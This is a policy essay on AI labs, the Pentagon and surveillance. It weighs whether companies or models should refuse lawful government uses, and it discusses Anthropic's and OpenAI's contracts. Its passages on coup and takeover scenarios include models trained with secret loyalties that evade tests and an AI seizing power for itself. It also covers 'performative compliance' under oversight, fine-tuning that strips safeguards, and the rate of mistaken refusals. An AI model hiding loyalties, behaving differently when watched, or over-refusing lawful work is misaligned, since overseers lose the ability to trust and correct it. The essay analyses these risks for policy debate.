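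The fewer people know about a project, the less likely it is that anyone will object. About 5 per cent of Google's staff signed the Maven letter. If each person who knows about a project has a 5 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objects is practically zero with 1,000 people, about 13 per cent with 40, and about 60 per cent with ten. This is a rough calculation, and the chance that nobody objects is probably higher in a cleared group, since its members have already chosen to do this work.

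A cleared employee who objects can't organise a petition among colleagues who don't know the facts. The employee can complain to an inspector general, who may investigate in secret, or resign without telling the public why. Some talk to reporters anyway. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, was a source for the *New York Times* story that exposed the NSA's warrantless surveillance in 2005, but by then the programme had run for four years.

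### Safeguards inside the network

OpenAI says it can do better than Anthropic did by staying involved after delivery. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after it made its deal, describes an arrangement in which the model runs only in the cloud and safety researchers with clearances stay involved, as Altman had proposed. OpenAI also runs its own safety software, including classifiers, which are programs that score a model's inputs and outputs for signs of a banned use. Some of its cleared engineers work alongside the government. OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

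OpenAI argues that running the model only in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon itself. That is right for a drone that must keep flying after an enemy jams its radio link. It is less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, or for software that runs in a data centre and picks targets for an officer who approves them in seconds.

Classifiers work best when a banned use is visible in the text, as with a request for a nerve agent recipe. Surveillance is harder to spot because an analyst who asks for a summary of somebody's messages may type the same words with or without a warrant.

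OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the Pentagon from using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, and that loosening them later would not loosen the contract. The published wording cites a dated Pentagon directive on testing such weapons, but the phrase about law, regulation and policy has no date.

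On 2 March, after the criticism, OpenAI published additional wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the model for domestic surveillance, including by buying personal data from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement. Both changes improve on the first version, but the word "intentionally" could still allow incidental collection. Under section 702, agencies obtain many Americans' messages this way when they target the foreigners those Americans write to.

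Officials object to several of these ideas, and to company influence in general. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He described this as "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power over operations beyond its usage rules, and offering exceptions loosened those rules. Michael still had a practical point, because a commander under fire can't wait for an executive to pick up the phone, and the executive may not be allowed to hear the details.

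AFP reported that Google's staff campaigners pointed to a Pentagon policy that bars outside entities from imposing controls on the Pentagon's AI systems. That policy is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its safety software. Trump's June ban on suppliers modifying a model without approval may also have narrowed that discretion since OpenAI announced it.

Cleared staff would at least know more than Anthropic did, but, like the phone companies' cleared employees, they may be more willing than their colleagues to agree.

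### The argument that automation removes the check

Secrecy shrinks the number of people who know, but somebody still has to do the work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove that need as well. Their main concern is a small group, perhaps one person, taking over a country. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who seize or abuse power can't do it alone. They need soldiers, police, officials and engineers to carry out their orders.
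2. Those people can refuse, stall or leak, and a leader who expects this may never try.
3. AI that could do their jobs as well as they do would let a leader replace them.
4. Developers can train AI to obey one person. A head of government could do this openly with new systems for the army or civil service, or someone at a lab could build in a secret loyalty that tests don't reveal.
5. A small group with such systems would no longer need anyone else's consent.

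The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 shows how people can check power by refusing orders. Members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

The argument also applies to abuses far short of a coup. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, and roughly twice as many informers, to watch some 16 million people. Software that reads messages could do part of that job with a tiny fraction of the staff. In Yahoo's reported email search of 2015, engineers had to write the program, and the security team then found it. If AI had done the engineering and the security work under the executives' instructions, there might have been no security chief to resign, as Alex Stamos did.

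### How far automation has gone

AI is not close to replacing an army, but it now does much of the labs' own work. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it said Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

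These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and used its own models to rate the work behind the second figure. A share of code is also weak evidence of who decided what to build. Also in September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which does defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. In a small independent test, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

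Humans still direct the work and can refuse to, but directing it takes fewer people than doing it. If one person in 20 would object, as assumed earlier, the chance that nobody on the team does rises from about 60 per cent to about 90 per cent when the team shrinks from ten people to two. If one of the two does object, a willing colleague with enough AI help may be able to do their share of the work.

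For a while, automation could instead give individual researchers more power to refuse. If a lab comes to depend on a few researchers who each direct hundreds of AI agents, losing one of them would hurt it more than losing an ordinary engineer hurt a company in 2018. Alex Turner's guess that ten people, or perhaps one, could stop a contract at Google would then be more plausible. But this would last only until AI could direct the agents too, and the lab would try hardest to keep those few researchers happy.

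AI also depends on the workers who make chips and the technicians who keep data centres powered and cooled. If they all stopped, the models would eventually stop too. Yet these workers are badly placed to refuse one particular use. Mark Klein could see AT&T's splitters and the locked room they fed, but a technician can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is translating letters or compiling a watch list. A walkout at a data centre would also affect all its other customers, and a strike at a chip factory would take much longer to have an effect because the chips already installed would keep running.

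The argument is much weaker for work that people must do in person. In 2026, arresting someone or occupying a building still takes police or soldiers. The argument is stronger for surveillance and data analysis because most of that work happens on computers. Intelligence agencies also ask technology companies for help with this work more often than any other kind.

One commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a different problem with the coup scenario. Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, with few humans left to control it, so an AI with its own aims could take power for itself. That danger might deter a careful plotter. It also means that the last possible refusal would come from the model.

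### Could the model itself refuse?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build AI agents to obey the law. Agents here are systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. The law would place duties on the agent itself without giving it the rights of a legal person. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), applies the idea to government. It argues that before officials give an agent any of the state's power, somebody should verify that it will obey the law even when its user tells it not to. American soldiers already have a similar duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders.

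Law-following AI would not have helped Anthropic keep its red lines, because it would do everything an "any lawful use" clause allows. It protects people against officials who break the law, but does not prevent lawful uses that the lab or its staff think are wrong.

A developer also has to decide whose reading of the law its model should follow. A model that deferred to government lawyers would have helped the NSA in 2001, as the phone companies did. A model that relied on its own judgment would have placed that judgment above the Justice Department's. The developer could instead train the model to ask for a specific document, such as a FISA court order, but on a classified network the model would have little way to check that the document was genuine. Officials could also split a job into small steps that each looked harmless.

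It is also unclear whether the training would last. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal half of the proposal workable but doubts the technical half. She worries about "performative compliance", in which a model obeys the law while people are testing it and breaks it once oversight weakens. The proposal's supporters don't claim to have solved this. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still describe the proposal as a "plausibly desirable" technology.

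Whoever trains the model also decides what it refuses. A lab can teach it to refuse uses that break the law, break the lab's own rules, or would hurt the lab's business, and a buyer may be unable to tell which it has done. According to Lawfare's summary, the government told the California court that it feared undisclosed guardrails built around Anthropic's "private view of morality". Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have a similar fear about hidden loyalty to a president, since the method that could hide a company's morals in a model could hide that too.

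A government that controlled an AI model's training could remove its refusals, possibly with little effort. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training on ten harmful examples, which cost under 20 cents, undid most of the safeguards in one of OpenAI's models. Newer models may resist this better, but that wouldn't stop a developer from removing its own safeguards.

The state's main objection, which the D.C. Circuit's majority found reasonable, is that it can't rely on a tool that may decline a lawful order. When one soldier refuses, an officer can ask why or give the order to somebody else. But every copy of a model has the same training, so a mistake in that training could stop the same task in every unit at once.

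When unlawful requests are rare, most of a model's refusals can be mistakes even if it seldom errs, and this favours the state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials send a model 100,000 requests a day and one is unlawful. A model that always catches the unlawful request but wrongly refuses one lawful request in 1,000 would refuse about 100 lawful requests a day. About 99 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes, and users would soon demand a version that doesn't refuse. The error rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half the refusals to be right.

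Testing partly addresses the objection. The Pentagon already tries each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real work, and the model stays the same afterwards, so testers could find many refusals before they mattered. If a lab also published what it had trained the model to refuse, officials could plan around those refusals or buy something else. But no test covers every situation, and the government says these models are too large and opaque to inspect.

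In a court brief of 20 October, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, warned that the D.C. Circuit's ruling would discourage such openness. MeriTalk reported their argument that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a supply-chain-risk designation. A lab might respond by removing its safeguards or by keeping quiet about them. If it kept quiet, the Pentagon would face the hidden guardrails it fears.

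A model could also report a doubtful request without refusing it. It would do the task, or pause briefly, and send a record to an inspector general or a judge with the right clearance. A mistaken report would take up some of an official's time rather than make an operation fail, so a high error rate would be easier to accept. But an unlawful order might be carried out before anyone read the report, and the check would depend on an inspector whom the president can usually dismiss.

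## Should a private company be able to refuse an elected government?

A lab that refuses its government is obstructing officials who were elected or who answer to someone who was. Some people think the lab should give way for that reason. Others think a company may turn down work like anyone else, or that the public needs companies that sometimes resist. Civil liberties groups mostly blame Congress, which could have decided by law whether to allow the disputed uses.

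### Elected officials should decide

Pentagon CTO Emil Michael told reporters in February 2026, days before the ultimatum to Anthropic, that a company adding its own rules on surveillance or weapons would be making policy, which was "not democratic". "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He also said the Pentagon wanted safeguards, but adjusted to its own lawful uses, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI*.

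Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, went further. In an interview reported by Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, he said that a defence company that restricts its customers more than the law requires wants a "corporatocracy". He made his best point in a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. If a contract bans autonomous weapons except for defence, somebody has to decide what "autonomous" means, and whether protecting a ship during an attack counts as defence. Luckey wants voters to be able to remove that person. Another Anduril founder, Trae Stephens (2026), in *Silicon Valley and Washington Must Build Together*, warned of "an unelected tyranny of technologists", though he also blamed a "broken bureaucracy". Both men have an interest in the question because Anduril depends on Pentagon business, but their argument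 doesn't depend on that interest.

The main objection is that "lawful" may permit a great deal. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a picture of every person's life at once. The ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued in a brief to the D.C. Circuit that existing law does not protect people from this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* expresses doubt that the department would follow the law in any case.

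Michael's claim to reporters that "we've always complied" is too strong. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began collecting phone records in 2001, and government investigators later concluded that FISA had not permitted the collection.

Luckey's side can reply that officials who stretch the law may lose in court or at the next election, whereas nobody can vote Amodei out. This is a good reply when the public knows what the officials are doing, but voters re-elected President Bush in November 2004, thirteen months before they learned that the NSA was intercepting Americans' communications without warrants.

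### A company may decline to sell

Amodei made a modest case for refusing. He wrote that it was "the Department's prerogative to select contractors most aligned with their vision". On this view, Anthropic's red lines applied only to its own product, and the Pentagon could use another company's product in any way the law allowed.

Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump administration, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that defence contracts routinely limit how the military uses what it buys. A satellite internet supplier may rule out use in certain countries, and a fighter jet's warranty may cover only certain conditions. The administration had also accepted Anthropic's two bans when it expanded the deal in 2025. Ball considered the freedom to refuse part of owning something. He imagined the military asking to buy everyone's search records from Google and threatening to blacklist the company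 if it refused. If the government could do that, he thought, private property would mean very little.

Ball recognized that his comparison was imperfect, since a limit on a jet describes what the jet can safely do, while a ban on surveillance is a judgment about what the military ought not to do. He thought the military probably shouldn't agree to limits of the second kind, and companies probably shouldn't seek them. Such limits can also reach the Pentagon through other contractors, which may build their products on Claude and pass on Anthropic's terms. He proposed that the Pentagon cancel the contract and write purchasing rules that stop its contractors from accepting such terms from their suppliers. Anthropic would have lost the classified work but kept the rest of its business.

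Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, raised a harder objection. Amodei had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argued that if AI really were that powerful, Anthropic would have to accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei, because no government would let a private company own nuclear weapons and dictate terms to the army. This is more a forecast than a justification, and Thompson conceded that current models are nowhere near that powerful. But his objection exposes a weakness in telling the state to buy elsewhere, which works only if there is another supplier. In February 2026 Claude was the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. By September several others had taken over most of its work, so a refusal then would have put much less pressure on the Pentagon.

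### Companies as a check on secret power

Some legal scholars value refusal for its benefit to the public, whatever rights the company has. In *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), Deeks argues that officials can use secrecy to hide unlawful acts, bad judgement and poor intelligence, and that the people who are supposed to catch this often can't. Congressional committees lack strong incentives to look, judges defer to claims that disclosure would do harm, and leakers usually break the law. A technology company may understand a secret operation better than any of them, and it can raise objections with officials without revealing the operation to anyone else. Yahoo did roughly this in 2007, when it argued before the FISA court on behalf of customers who didn't know about the government's demand for their data. Deeks adds that companies can act as a check only while the government needs their cooperation.

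The objection is that nobody chose these companies to decide when the state should be refused. Tech Policy Press' *Who's Regulating Police Technology* gives an example that supports both sides. Police sometimes send Google a geofence demand, which asks for data on every phone that was near a crime scene. Since 2020 Google has objected to any such demand without a search warrant. In *Chatrie*, a case that reached the Supreme Court, the police had obtained a warrant because Google insisted on one before the courts required it. The justices' reasoning strongly suggests that the police do need a warrant, so Google's policy was probably right. The article still calls it "ominous" that a corporation has so much control over investigations, and a later policy might be wrong.

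Rozenshtein argues that companies strengthen democratic control of surveillance when they rally public opinion or bring in Congress and the courts, and weaken it when they design products that block lawful searches. By that test, Apple strengthened democratic control when it fought the FBI in court but weakened it with its passcode protections. Apple could reply that Congress was free to require access to locked phones and had not done so. That reply works for a public dispute over a product anyone can buy, but it is much weaker for a limit in a classified contract, which most legislators may never see.

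### Congress should set the limits

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) supported Anthropic in court but disliked having Americans' privacy depend on contract talks between a company and the government. In March 2026 it wrote that both had poor records on civil liberties. The government was already buying the kind of data Amodei described. Customs and Border Protection had bought data from the online advertising industry, and immigration officers used a tool that maps millions of people's devices. EFF thinks Congress and the courts should set the limits.

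Many of the others agree. Amodei told an interviewer, "I actually do believe it is Congress's job." Thompson, who wanted Anthropic to back down, also thought new laws were the right answer to AI surveillance. By Michael's own account of democracy, the Pentagon would have to obey such laws.

Congress has not passed these laws, however. In 2024 the House approved a bill to stop agencies buying personal data, and the Senate blocked it. Ball wrote that passing a law is "no longer Plan A" for anyone who wants a result soon. If so, telling a company to wait for Congress may mean telling it to help in the meantime. The foundation defends a company's right to refuse while Congress does nothing, but it objects that the protection a refusal offers lasts only as long as an executive wants it to. Google's weapons pledge, for example, lasted less than seven years.

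Legislation would not remove Luckey's problem, because Congress would also have to define "autonomous", though courts could then interpret the definition in public. Congress may also decide to compel companies to help, as it did in 2024 when it widened the group that must assist with section 702 surveillance. People who want Congress to decide, but think it decided wrongly, must accept the result or rely on a court or a company willing to refuse.

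### Three hard cases

Hardly anyone would object if a lab turned down a Pentagon contract because the profit was too small, so it seems odd to object when the lab turns down the same contract on principle. A defender of the Pentagon can answer that the motive is irrelevant and the problem is the conditions. A company that stays away leaves the military free to use whatever it buys from others, while Anthropic wanted to sell and to restrict how its product was used. But that objection doesn't apply to Google's departure from Project Maven, which Luckey also condemned. He said the result would have been a world where Silicon Valley executives had "more foreign policy power than the president". That is hard to reconcile with what happened, since Palantir took over and the programme grew.

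Commercial motives are a bigger problem for people who see companies as a check on government. Google's 2006 fight over search records put the government's demand before a judge, even if Google mainly wanted good publicity. But *Cooperation or Resistance?* quotes Rozenshtein's warning that companies may resist in order to "generate trust that may ultimately prove unearned". A company that resists to please its customers has little reason to continue once they stop caring about the issue.

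The Pentagon's case is strongest when a request is plainly lawful and urgent. Michael's example was a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a person to make every decision. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, the dispute over autonomous weapons followed a debate about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. No commander should have to ask an executive's permission in those 90 seconds, and the arguments for refusal don't require it, because a company can be free to decline a contract without being free to withdraw in the middle of an attack.

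The example doesn't show that the Pentagon needed Claude for the job, though. Since about 1980, American warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, without a language model. Amodei objected that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets alone, and a short deadline makes an error harder to catch.

Requests for data can be urgent too. If a child has been kidnapped, American law allows but does not require a provider to give the police a suspect's messages without a warrant when the provider believes in good faith that someone may die. Most people would condemn a provider that refused in such a case, including people who think it should have the right to refuse.

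The telephone companies' help to the NSA after 2001 is a difficult case for everyone. By Michael's account of democracy, they might seem to have behaved well, because they did what an elected president asked. But an elected Congress had passed FISA to stop such surveillance without a court's approval. The elected government was therefore giving them two conflicting instructions, and only the one in the statute was public. Even Thompson wrote that one might have hoped the telephone companies would take a stand like Anthropic's.

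The freedom to refuse also does not do much for customers, since a company may be eager to help the state. The companies that mattered most failed completely as a check on secrecy. People who rely on legislation have to explain why a clear statute did not work. It failed partly because nobody enforced it. Congress later granted the companies immunity, which ended the lawsuits that might have made the next company more careful.

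### Punishment for criticism

There is more agreement about how the government may respond to a refusal. Amodei and Ball both accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic, but not that it could punish the company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also objected to the punishment, and in a court brief with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and others, it supported Anthropic's argument that the First Amendment does not let the government coerce a company into rewriting its code. Thompson, despite his forecast, called Hegseth's announcement an extreme measure and said he did not want Anthropic destroyed. Foretek (2026) reported that the former security officials who supported a rehearing argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

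The Pentagon says it acted because Anthropic refused the access it needed, not because of the company's opinions, and the D.C. Circuit's majority agreed. Both sides mostly accept that the government should not punish a company for its opinions, but they disagree about whether it did so here. They also disagree about whether a refusal can be a form of speech. As EFF noted, Judge Lin left open whether the First Amendment protects a company's choices about how customers use its technology. If it does, the government could not easily separate punishing the refusal from punishing the opinion behind it.

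### What evidence could settle

Several of the disputes are about facts. Anthropic called Michael's story about having to phone for exceptions "patently false", and he replied that 20 people in the room could confirm it, according to Pirate Wires. Sworn testimony from some of them would help show whether the company wanted a say in live operations or only a contract with fixed limits.

Anthropic also said the Pentagon's last offer contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", Fortune (2026) reported. Publishing the drafts would let outside lawyers judge how much the Pentagon had conceded. An inspector general could find out which purchased data the Pentagon runs through AI models and whether it includes information about Americans. Tests could measure how often a model picks the wrong target, though the Pentagon would probably classify the results.

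Some of the disagreement would remain after all this. Suppose the inspector general found that the Pentagon was using AI to build profiles of millions of Americans from purchased data, and that this was entirely legal. Under Michael's argument, labs should still supply the model until Congress changed the law, while under Amodei's, a lab could stop at once. The choice between them depends on whether a harmful policy that voters can eventually reverse is worse than an executive's veto that they can't reverse.
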